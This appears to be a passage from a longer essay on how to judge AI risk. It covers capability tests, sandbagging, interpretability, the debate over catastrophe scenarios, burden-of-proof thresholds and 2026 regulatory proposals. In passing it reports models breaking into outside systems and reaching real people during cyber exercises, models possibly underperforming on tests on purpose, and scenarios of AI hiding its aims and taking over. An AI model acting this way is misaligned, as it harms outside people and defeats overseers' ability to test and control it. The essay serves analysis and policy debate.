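The argument that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities can be strong for weak models. A model that can't write a working ten-line program can't carry out a long cyberattack, and its failures at everyday tasks support the safety test results. It is also unlikely to be hiding its abilities, since that would require it to recognise the test and decide how badly to perform.

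Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind's argument is circular here. A low score shows that a model lacks situational awareness only if the model isn't aware enough to score low on purpose. The objection is weaker if the model also struggles with ordinary work that its developer trained it to do well, because it has less reason to hide its ability there.

That defence gets harder to use as models improve. The Claude models in Anthropic's incidents worked for 10 to 34 hours per run, so nobody could argue that they were unable to pursue a long task. Developers also want models to plan well and understand their surroundings, because these abilities make them more useful. DeepMind expected its own argument to cover only the immediate successors of the models it tested, for up to four months.

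Once a model has dangerous abilities, its developer has to show that it won't use them, which UK AISI calls "a significantly harder scientific problem". A single demonstration is enough to prove that a model has an ability, but a model that behaves well in a thousand situations may still behave badly in the next.

A model's failure at a task is stronger evidence that it lacks the ability if testers have switched off its safeguards, given it good tools and allowed it many attempts. But these measures also make the tests more dangerous. UK AISI had switched off some safety filters and allowed internet access to find out what models could do, which gave Mythos 5 the opportunity to reach real people. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. This is safer, but a sealed environment may be less realistic and easier for a model to recognise as artificial.

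Interpretability research, which examines what happens inside a model, might eventually distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that has it but isn't using it. Behavioural tests can't do this reliably, and Barrett and colleagues criticised DeepMind for relying on them almost exclusively. So far the evidence from interpretability is modest. When Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internals, it found only weak evidence that some of the model's statements about being in a simulation did not match its internal state.

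Outside reviewers can also check whether a developer tested the right version, tried hard enough and reported the bad results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models in October 2025 and March 2026. Barrett and colleagues consider these reviews the closest work to their own, though Barrett's team had only limited contact with DeepMind. For the 2026 incidents, Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and to let employees share confidential information with it.

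METR's March review covered Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of that model had broken into outside systems in January, in the incident that Anthropic's first search missed. Anthropic's staff didn't find the incident until August, while they were gathering transcripts to share with METR, so METR could not have taken it into account in March, however careful its review was.

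## Whether the lack of an agreed disaster scenario counts against AI risk

Tests can show what existing models do, but many people worry more about what far more capable ones will do. Sceptics often reply by asking how exactly the catastrophe would happen. In premises, their argument is:

1. If advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, somebody could describe in convincing detail how it would happen.
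2. Nobody has done so.
3. So the risk is low.

This argument works like an inspector's clean report. If premise 1 is true, people who look for routes to catastrophe will usually find any that exist. Premise 2 is that they have found none.

### What sceptics have said

Few sceptics put it so baldly. The economist Tyler Cowen comes closest. On a podcast in 2023 he said he had asked well-informed people for a mathematical model of how AI is supposed to end the world, like the models of COVID and climate change that anyone can inspect and test against data. He concluded that "there isn't a single model done", according to excerpts in *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, a forum post. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, such as the risk of human extinction.)

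Others complain that the arguments are vague. Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, criticised them for relying on "fuzzy, abstract concepts" such as optimisation power, and on toy examples like the AI that turns the world into paperclips. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, thinks the early arguments were useful for identifying things that could go wrong, but didn't show that anything would.

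Catastrophic misalignment occurs when an AI system causes a disaster that neither its developer nor its user intended. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call this risk "speculative", meaning that further research might show it to be zero. As a reason to expect safety, they argue that organisations try a new system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a system that took commands too literally would fail early and its developers would redesign it.

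Not all of these critics conclude that the risk is low. Garfinkel found the published arguments indecisive but still ranked AI safety well above most other causes.

### Losing to a stronger player

People who worry about AI often answer premise 1 with an analogy to chess. A club player playing a master can be almost sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. Anyone who could predict the master's moves could play them, and would be as strong as the master.

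Chess ratings even put a number on this. If a player's rating is *D* points below the opponent's, the player's expected score (1 for a win, ½ for a draw) is

1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

In chess, the Elo formula gives a player rated 800 points below their opponent an expected score of 1/101, or about 1%. The formula uses no information about openings or tactics, so a prediction can be reliable without any account of how it will come true.

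The analogy disproves premise 1 as a general rule, but it doesn't show that people would lose to an AI. Chess ratings summarise many past games, and there is no record of contests between humanity and a superintelligent machine. A chess opponent also certainly wants to win, whereas an AI might not want to defeat people. Finally, chess players start with the same pieces, but people would start with control of the power stations, the armies and the data centres. An advantage like that can outweigh skill, just as a master who starts without a queen can lose to a club player.

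Narayanan and Kapoor think games are misleading for another reason. They argue that calculating speed, which is largely why computers beat people at chess, matters much less in most real tasks. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that there is no reason for the limit of what is possible to be exactly the limit of human ability. This is a good reply to the claim that AI can't surpass people, but it doesn't establish how much an AI could achieve by surpassing them.

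### Why a detailed story is usually improbable

Every detail added to a story makes it less likely to come true. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the scenario has an 11% chance. But many unlikely scenarios can add up. If there are thirty catastrophe scenarios, at most one of which can happen, and each has a 0.5% chance, a catastrophe is 15% likely, even though a sceptic could correctly call each one far-fetched. People also tend to underestimate causes missing from a list, as the students did with the car that wouldn't start.

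Adding up scenarios does less to support concern about AI risk if they all share a step. Suppose every route to catastrophe requires an AI system to develop harmful aims and people to fail to stop it. If the first has a 30% chance, and the second has a 30% chance once the first has happened, the total risk can't exceed 9%, however many routes there are. Shahin Kaveh's objection that people would notice the preparations for a simultaneous attack everywhere concerns such a step. A sceptic gains much more by attacking a shared step than by showing that one scenario is unlikely.

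The demand for detail can also be impossible to satisfy, because critics can dismiss a general description of the danger as vague and a detailed one as improbable. Cowen asks for a model of how the world would end, but he also says that "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely".

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

That remark comes from Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), in which Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism". He argues that nobody can foresee what AI will bring, just as nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels. He calls extinction a distant possibility, like every other specific future, and concludes that "we should take the plunge".

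Scott Alexander replied in the Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because nobody can predict how something will go, it will be fine. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, but that would be no reason to relax. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want, with human extinction as one of them, would not justify giving extinction a 1% chance, because the length of the list depends on how finely its author divides the possibilities.

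Alexander then makes a similar mistake by saying that total uncertainty about a statement calls for a probability of 50%. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify any particular probability, high or low. For example, "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little" can't all have a 50% chance.

He is also only partly fair to Cowen, who does not say that AI is safe. Cowen's case for going ahead is that the world is about to become unpredictable anyway, that AI offers immense benefits, and that China might otherwise take the lead. A person could accept all this and still think the danger is considerable. But Cowen also calls extinction "distant", which doesn't follow from agnosticism.

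Cowen's historical examples are about long-term effects, which are hard to foresee. A forum reply, *Response to Tyler Cowen’s Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn*, points out that engineers can predict that a certain design of nuclear plant might melt down without knowing how nuclear power will change society.

### Does the objection prove too much?

Sceptics have a strong counterargument. If people should fear a technology because it might be dangerous in a way nobody has thought of, they should have refused the printing press, the railway and the telephone. Cowen mocks such fear by imagining somebody who objects to fire because "Everything will burn!"

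The counterargument works against anyone who argues from ignorance alone, so people who worry about AI need a reason to single it out. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, gives one in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He argues that companies are racing to build systems that are smarter than people and have goals of their own, and that nobody knows how to make such systems reliably behave as intended. None of this was true of the telephone. A sceptic may think Bengio is wrong about where the technology is heading, but has to argue that point rather than list harmless inventions.

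Lists of false alarms are weak evidence for the same reason. In another post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander notes that people cite old fears about overpopulation or coffee to argue that the fear of AI is groundless. Others can cite tobacco and leaded petrol, which people feared too little. We can't infer much about new technologies in general from either list without a fair count of both kinds of case.

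### What the failed attempts show

Sceptics are right that repeated failure to construct a convincing scenario is some evidence of safety. The table shows how much this failure should change people's minds, assuming that someone could write a convincing scenario only if AI could cause a catastrophe.

| Estimated chance of danger at the start | After no scenario, if a real danger had a 30% chance of producing one | After no scenario, if it had an 80% chance |
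|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 7.2% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 41% | 17% |

As with the inspected machines, people's starting estimates matter, and here they matter more than the missing scenario.

A failed attempt is more informative if it fails for a reason that would also defeat other attempts. Garfinkel gave some reasons of this kind against the paperclip story. In the story, people build a very capable system and then give it a goal, whereas developers train machine learning systems towards a goal as the systems gradually become more capable. The story also depends on human wishes being too subtle for a machine to learn, but machines already learn subtle things that nobody can specify, such as how to recognise a face. These objections weaken the paperclip story and others like it, but they are less effective against a scenario in which an AI system understands what people want and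 pursues something else.

Garfinkel warned people who worry about AI risk about "justification drift", in which they stay just as worried while their reasons keep changing. People should change their arguments when they learn more, but they should also become somewhat less worried when an argument they relied on fails.

Sceptics also suspect that people who look for danger report what they find and not what they fail to find. Someone who predicts every conceivable failure gets credit when one happens, and hardly anyone remembers the predictions that were wrong. Alexander explains how to allow for a one-sided search. If someone sets out to find reasons why Russia will win a war and reports that it has good tanks, that should barely change our estimate of who will win, because each side is bound to be better at something.

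Readers also have reason to give less weight to an alarming transcript that somebody picked out of millions. A failure rate is less open to this kind of selection, especially if the researchers also publish the results of models that behaved well, as the UK AI Security Institute did. AI companies have an incentive to make their own products look safe, so readers can't correct for bias by being sceptical of only the bad news.

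### Asking for a demonstration

Security researchers often won't take a flaw seriously until someone shows them a working attack, called a proof of concept. This requirement saves them from chasing imaginary flaws, and it is fair because people can usually demonstrate an attack on a spare computer without hurting anyone.

Nobody can safely demonstrate a global catastrophe, and the systems that people fear most don't exist yet. A sceptic who insists on such a demonstration is asking for proof of a disaster before it happens, as NASA's managers did with Roger Boisjoly. But sceptics can reasonably ask for demonstrations of parts of a disaster scenario, such as an AI system deceiving its overseers or copying itself to another computer. If serious attempts produced none of these, that would be good evidence against the whole scenario.

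Cowen's request for a model is easier to meet, and even a bad model would help critics see which assumption to attack. In the discussion under the forum post about his challenge, one person offered $300 for a model of how quickly AI could improve itself. The offer included a sensible check that the model did not imply such an AI should already have "eaten" everyone in 1982. Another person built a model in which AI systems become less aligned once they are better at deception than people are at oversight. That person reported that Cowen agreed it was cool but not actual evidence. This seems right, because the result follows from the builder's assumptions about deception and oversight.

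Formal risk assessments have worked better in physics. *Where's the foom?*, another forum post, mentions the fear at Los Alamos in the 1940s that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists could calculate the risk because they had a theory of nuclear reactions. Nobody has a comparable theory of how advanced AI will behave, so nobody can calculate whether it is dangerous or safe.

### Where the starting estimates come from

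In a forum post, Garfinkel suggests that some people who worry about AI start with a probability of disaster near 50% and ask for evidence that would lower it. Others, including Garfinkel, start with a low probability and need persuading.

Past cases can support either starting point. Alexander notes that none of about a hundred major inventions has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. He also counts about a dozen times among humanity's ancestors when a more intelligent species succeeded a less intelligent one. The older species died out each time, which suggests a risk near 100%. Neither comparison is good, because most inventions don't make plans and some of those older species may have disappeared partly by evolving into the newer ones.

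Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody has a sound basis for putting a probability on AI catastrophe, and they contrast this risk with nuclear war, which they don't consider speculative. The AI Futures Project answers that forecasts of nuclear war are also shaky. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. The project admits that AI catastrophe is harder to forecast but considers this a difference of degree.

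They are right that a risk can deserve attention without a reliable estimate of its probability. But they read Narayanan and Kapoor as wanting governments to set the risk aside, whereas the essay recommends more research, monitoring of AI failures, and defences that would help whichever side is right. Its own example of a speculative risk is an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The astronomers settled the question by making more observations.

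Garfinkel adds that people may worry about AI partly because it is hard to analyse. Many dangers seem plausible at first, and most turn out to be less serious once researchers understand them. This doesn't justify worrying less in advance. Suppose somebody gives a danger a 10% chance and expects better understanding to lower this to 1% nine times out of ten. For the average to remain 10%, better understanding must raise the estimate to 91% the other time. 10% is still the right figure until they know which it will be.

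Expert opinion somewhat supports an intermediate starting estimate. Bengio cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing harm on the scale of extinction. He trusts this to some extent, much as he would trust economists' long-term forecasts. But the researchers' answers are not independent. When Garfinkel reviewed the arguments in 2018, most of the detailed writing was one book by Nick Bostrom and essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and very few sceptical experts had written careful replies.

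### Scenarios and incidents since 2024

Premise 2 is no longer true if it means that nobody has described a catastrophe in detail. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, which Alexander helped write. In this scenario, an AI company uses its models to speed up its research until the models far surpass people. The government and military come to rely on the models, which learn to pursue aims of their own while appearing obedient. In one of the two endings, the models kill nearly everyone with biological weapons, and in the other, people regain control.

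The scenario has not persuaded most sceptics. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through the economy and to speed up research only gradually. Kaveh and Steven Pinker still found the scenarios implausible in 2026. So premise 2 is true if it means that nobody has produced a scenario that sceptics accept, but its truth then depends partly on what sceptics are willing to accept. Sceptics would make the disagreement easier to settle by saying in advance which step they doubt and what would change their minds.

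*AI 2027* is also only weak evidence of danger, because a talented writer can make up a frightening story about a safe technology. Suppose people would write a convincing scenario for 30% of dangerous technologies and 20% of safe ones. Seeing such a scenario should then raise a 10% estimate of danger to only about 14%.

The misbehaviour that researchers observed in 2026 is better evidence, but it concerns only the beginning of the story:

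| Step towards a catastrophe | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A model does serious things that its developer didn't want | Observed several times, in cybersecurity exercises |
| It does them in ordinary use, with its safeguards on | The incidents in the exercises are weak evidence of this |
| It has a lasting aim of its own and hides it | Anthropic found no sign of this in its four incidents, but tests could miss it |
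| It gains enough power that people can't stop it | Only arguments and scenarios |
| It uses that power to cause a catastrophe | Only arguments and scenarios |

Narayanan and Kapoor expected badly behaved systems to fail early, without doing much harm. The incidents count partly against this view, because Mythos 5 reached real companies and people. But its developer found out long before anything catastrophic happened, and could try to correct later models. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that they expect people to deal with deceptive AI in the same way, as an engineering problem that developers keep working on.

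How much the incidents should change somebody's estimate depends on what they expected. A person who had given the first step a 50% chance, and now considers it certain, should double their estimate for the whole chain if nothing else has changed. That would take a sceptic from 0.1% to 0.2% and a worrier from 20% to 40%. Somebody who was already sure that models would misbehave like this has no reason to change their estimate.

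## Who should have to prove what, and how firmly

Two people who agree that an AI system has a 2% chance of causing a disaster may still disagree about whether to build it. The decision also depends on how much there is to gain and lose, and on who has to supply the missing evidence.

### A threshold for going ahead

Suppose that, compared with not going ahead, using a system gains *B* if it is safe and loses *L* if it is dangerous. If the probability of danger is *p*, the average gain is (1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *L*. This is above zero only if

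*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

When the inspectors who catch 90% of dangerous machines find nothing, a 20% chance of danger falls to 2.4%. If *L* is 10 times *B*, the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%, so 2.4% is acceptable. If *L* is 10,000 times *B*, the threshold is about 0.01%, and 2.4% is about 240 times higher. The inspectors would have to catch more than 99.96% of dangerous machines to get below that threshold.

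The formula gives a standard of proof similar to the ones courts use. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

The formula also suggests who should bear the burden of proof. If *L* equals *B*, the threshold is 50%, so a council that starts with a 20% estimate of danger should approve the machine unless a critic supplies evidence against it. If *L* is 10 times *B*, the same council should refuse unless the owner supplies evidence of safety. Putting the burden on developers is also practical, because they know their systems best and can test them most easily. If missing evidence counted in their favour, they would have a reason not to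 look for signs of danger.

The people who gain *B* are often not the people who would suffer *L*. Suppose the public would lose 10,000 times what it gains if there were a disaster, but the company would lose only 10 times what it gains, because a bankrupt company can't pay for the rest of the damage. The company could then sincerely accept a 9% risk of disaster when the public's limit is 0.01%.

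### What waiting is worth

The threshold is based on comparing going ahead with never going ahead, but people can often wait and learn more. Suppose *L* is 10 times *B* and the chance of danger is 5%. The owner gains 0.45*B* on average by using the machine now. If the owner has it inspected first and scraps it if inspectors find a danger, the average gain is 0.90*B*. The owner should therefore wait for the inspection unless the delay reduces the average gain by more than 0.45*B*, even though the chance of danger is below the threshold.

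Waiting has this value only if somebody uses the time to learn something that could change the decision. Waiting is most valuable when the harm would be irreversible. If the owner can switch the machine off before it does much damage, running it may be the best way to learn.

It also matters whether waiting postpones the benefit or destroys it. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) calls the stakes of over-regulating AI "minuscule" beside those of under-regulating it, and thinks that a society that stopped developing AI would probably start again. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the forum user wolajacy (2026) replies to such views that a pause would scare off investors and might be very hard to reverse. Wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. The value of *B* in the formula is therefore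 very different for someone who expects a pause to last five years than for someone who expects it to last forever.

### Drugs, reactors and chemicals

American drug law moved the burden of proof in two stages. In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about 100 people. No law had required its maker to test it for safety. From 1938 companies had to send evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug, but they could start selling it if the FDA didn't object within a set time.

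In 1960 a company applied to sell a sedative called thalidomide, and Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly refused the application as incomplete. She did not yet know that the drug caused birth defects, only that the evidence of its safety was poor. Thalidomide harmed around 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few in the United States. In 1962 Congress ended the automatic approval of drugs when the FDA did not object in time, and required companies to show that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Before the Challenger launch, NASA's managers also had poor evidence of safety, but they asked the engineers to prove that launching was dangerous.

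Nuclear operators need a licence before they can run a plant, and the standard is partly numerical. According to *Affirmative safety* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI, American reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years per reactor. A fleet of 100 reactors that only just met this limit would have one such accident per century on average. Nobody could confirm the figure by watching one reactor, so designers must calculate it and a regulator must judge the calculation.

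Until 2007 the European Union required companies to test new chemicals but let them keep selling about 100,000 that had been on the market by 1981 unless the authorities showed a danger. The authorities had too little information to do this for most of the older chemicals, and the companies had little reason to produce more data. The rule also gave manufacturers a reason to keep using an old, untested chemical instead of developing a safer one.

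The EU's REACH law follows the principle "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical per year must register it and supply safety data. But the authorities must still show that a chemical's risk is unacceptable before they can restrict it. For certain very hazardous chemicals, including some that cause cancer, a company needs permission for each use. To get it, the company must show either that it controls the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

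### "Nothing can be proved safe"

Britain's Health and Safety Executive sorts risks into three bands by the yearly chance of death. It normally considers a risk above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, unacceptable. It treats a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. A risk in between is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means the operator must keep adding protection until the cost of the next step would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

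For example, suppose a new alarm at a petrol depot would cut one worker's risk of death from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 a year for 20 years. On average, it would prevent 0.0018 deaths. If the operator values preventing a death at £2 million, the alarm is worth £3,600. The operator should probably buy it for £5,000, which isn't grossly more than £3,600, but needn't buy it for £200,000. In a prosecution, British law makes the employer prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

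This procedure answers the complaint that safety is impossible to prove, but it depends on the operator's estimate of the risk. An operator who has overlooked a hazard will also overlook the protection against it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a similar view of AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that nobody can reduce its risks "to precisely zero" but that the right choices can make them "very small". A regulator would need a number for "very small" before anyone could check whether a company had achieved it.

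### The case against a heavy burden

The precautionary principle is the idea that people should guard against serious harm before science has proved it will happen. A weak form, from the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, only rules out using a lack of full certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A stronger form puts the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a potentially harmful activity.

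The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. If a government blocks a nuclear plant because it might be dangerous, power companies may burn more coal, which kills people. Applied consistently, the principle would forbid that too. Sunstein thought people miss this because they apply the principle only to the danger they happen to be thinking about.

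This is a good objection to any rule that counts the risks of only one choice. It doesn't apply to the threshold formula, because *B* and *L* both measure the difference between going ahead and not going ahead. A death from coal smoke therefore counts as much as a death from radiation. Sunstein also accepted special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as governments consider what the precautions cost.

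Delay can also kill people. Britain authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine on 2 December 2020, and the United States authorised it nine days later, when more than 2,000 Americans were dying of the disease every day. Earlier approval would have saved only a small share of them, since doses were scarce and took weeks to work. But a regulator who approves a deadly drug will hear from the victims' families, while people who die waiting for a good one usually can't be identified. This gives regulators a reason to be more cautious than the formula justifies.

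Regulators could reasonably lower the standard of proof where delay does more harm, while leaving the burden of proof on the developer. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to approve drugs for serious illnesses on early signs of benefit, and the company then has to run further studies. A similar rule for AI might let a developer use a model in medical research, under close control, before anyone has shown that it is safe to release to the public.

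Critics also worry that a heavy burden of proof gives the advantage to less careful developers. *Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of AI companies, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Suppose a careful company's system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's has a 10% chance. If the careful company's system replaces the rival's, going ahead halves the risk. If both systems are built and the risks are independent, the total risk rises from 10% to 14.5%. A company that cites careless rivals as a reason to go ahead should therefore have to show that its system would replace a more dangerous one. This argument is much weaker against a law that binds both companies, though such a law won't stop a rival in another country.

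### Asking AI companies to show safety

In 2023 Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, objected to a norm that seemed to be forming around AI testing. Some people thought a company should be free to release a model as long as independent testers couldn't find anything wrong with it. Wasil argued that this put the burden of proof on a small team of testers, and that companies should instead have to supply evidence that a model is safe, which a government or government-approved body should review.

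One commenter replied that this would amount to banning AI development. The commenter argued that requiring developers to prove safety makes sense when people know that some designs are safe and want companies to use them. Nobody knows what a proof of safety for an advanced model would look like. Wasil answered that regulating AI this way is different from banning it. The commenter is right that a standard nobody can meet works as a ban. But developers of weak models can meet a high standard by showing that their models lack dangerous abilities, so the ban would cover only models that might be dangerous. Whether that is too strict depends on the starting estimate of danger and on *L*.

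Another commenter preferred the phrase "burden of evidence" because they expected that, in practice, a company would report how much effort it had put into attacking its model and say it had found no problems. If a regulator accepted such a report without asking how good the search was, moving the burden to the company would change very little.

*Affirmative safety* proposes a standard in which regulators would choose categories of risk and a limit for each, and developers would have to show regulators that their activities stay below the limits. In its illustrative table, the limit is 1 in 100,000 for humans losing control of AI and 1 in 1,000 for a severe economic shock. By the threshold formula, a limit of 1 in 100,000 is right if the loss would be about 100,000 times the gain. The table doesn't give a period for these limits. This matters because if companies released 100 models a year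 and each carried the full 1 in 100,000 risk, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 1,000.

Developers could supply evidence about a model's behaviour, its internal workings and its training. One proposed test would check whether the developer's tools can catch a deceptive model. Testers would prepare perhaps 100 models that behave identically in the test, an unknown number of them secretly deceptive, and the developer would have to identify the deceptive ones by examining the models' internals. This would measure the tools' detection rate directly. The tools might still miss deception that arises naturally, if it differs from the kind the testers trained into the models. When the proposal came out in 2024, research on models' internals had not yet produced anything that could meaningfully strengthen an argument for safety.

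Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that companies will produce what Greenblatt calls high-assurance safety cases, which might have to show that a company's total risk of causing an existential catastrophe is below 0.25%. If companies build an AI that outperforms top human experts within four years, Greenblatt puts the chance that they produce such a safety case below 20%. They would need to protect the model from the world's best state hackers and rule out scheming. Even if all the evidence on scheming looked favourable, Greenblatt could imagine lowering its probability only to around 3%. To reach 0.25%, a company would need another argument that cut the probability by a factor of about 12.

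Greenblatt also expects companies to carry on without such a safety case, and thinks that a relatively responsible company often should, because it could use its models to reduce the danger from others. So Greenblatt prefers tests that could reveal danger clearly enough to change what people do over tests that would matter only if they showed safety. That is a sensible way to choose research if nobody will enforce a burden of proof, but it doesn't show that governments shouldn't enforce one.

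### What companies and laws require now

Some companies have put a burden of proof on themselves. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against theft of the model and against its use for making weapons. Its policy required these protections for any model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it applied the protections because it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models.

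OpenAI also acted before it was sure. In August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, "may meet" the company's critical threshold for hacking ability, and described stronger monitoring and security. Two weeks later, its *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

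In both cases the company wrote the standard and decided whether it had met it. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, saying that structured safety documents should be required before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because models behave in more complex ways with each new level of ability.

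Laws now require large developers to show some things to other people:

| Law | What the developer must show | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Its safety framework, a summary of its risk assessment for each new frontier model, and any critical safety incident within 15 days | The public; incidents go to the state |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Its safety framework, and any critical safety incident within 72 hours | The public; incidents go to the state |
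| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Similar information, with an annual audit from 2028 | The public and the state; independent auditors |
| European Union, AI Act | That it has assessed and reduced the serious risks of its most capable general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office |

The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that the Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier AI developers. California's law mainly requires developers to describe how they handle risk. They set their own limits and don't need the state's permission to release a model. A developer could comply fully and still have weak evidence of safety, although the required descriptions would make that easier for critics to see. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect the way California carries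 out its law to affect AI governance elsewhere.

The EU comes closer to imposing a standard of proof. Developers that sign its voluntary code of practice agree to explain to the AI Office why they consider a model's remaining risks acceptable. The office can evaluate models itself and, if necessary, have one taken off the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue. In New York, according to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company the law covers.

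### The proposals of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei and OpenAI both published proposals for stricter rules. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei wants companies to complete a risk assessment whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. The government could block training or release if a model posed "an unacceptable risk to the public".

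Under this plan, companies would have to supply much more evidence, and outsiders would check it. But as Amodei words the power to block a model, the government could use it only after finding the model too dangerous. If the evidence were unclear, the company could apparently go ahead. Congress could reverse this by requiring the government to find the risk acceptable before a model can proceed.

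OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, so it could not proceed on unclear evidence. However, Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen if one didn't.

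David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that large companies can absorb fixed costs that small ones can't. This is a serious objection to making every business that adapts a small model write a long risk assessment, but a weaker one to rules for frontier models alone, since few start-ups can afford to train one. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, which people can download and strip of their safeguards, so exempting small developers would leave some of the risk unregulated.

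Other critics think the companies would still have too much influence. In an earlier essay, Amodei compared outside monitors at Anthropic to bank regulators. David Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that bank regulators are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei's November plan partly meets this objection by giving the government power to block a model. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have followed every rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but adds that liability isn't enough on its own, because a company that causes a large enough disaster will never be able to pay for it.

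The AI Futures Project criticises the proposals as not cautious enough. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, opposes relying on a rule that a company must convince outside auditors a model is safe before deploying it. Nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would therefore have to make judgements without a principled basis, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and might approve dangerous models. The rule could also take effect too late, because thieves can steal a company's research before it deploys anything.

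Westover's second point is a good reason to regulate training and security as well as release. The first point shows that a burden of proof is only as good as the people who decide whether a company has met it. But auditors could refuse to approve a model when they can't tell whether it is safe, and Westover is in effect predicting that they won't. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, agrees that disputed judgements are unavoidable but still wants the government to have the power to block models, since the alternative is to trust the companies.

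Lifland prefers limits that don't depend on judging each model, such as a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Amodei proposes one such limit, a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The delay would be useful if researchers learned enough during it to change a decision, but Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development.
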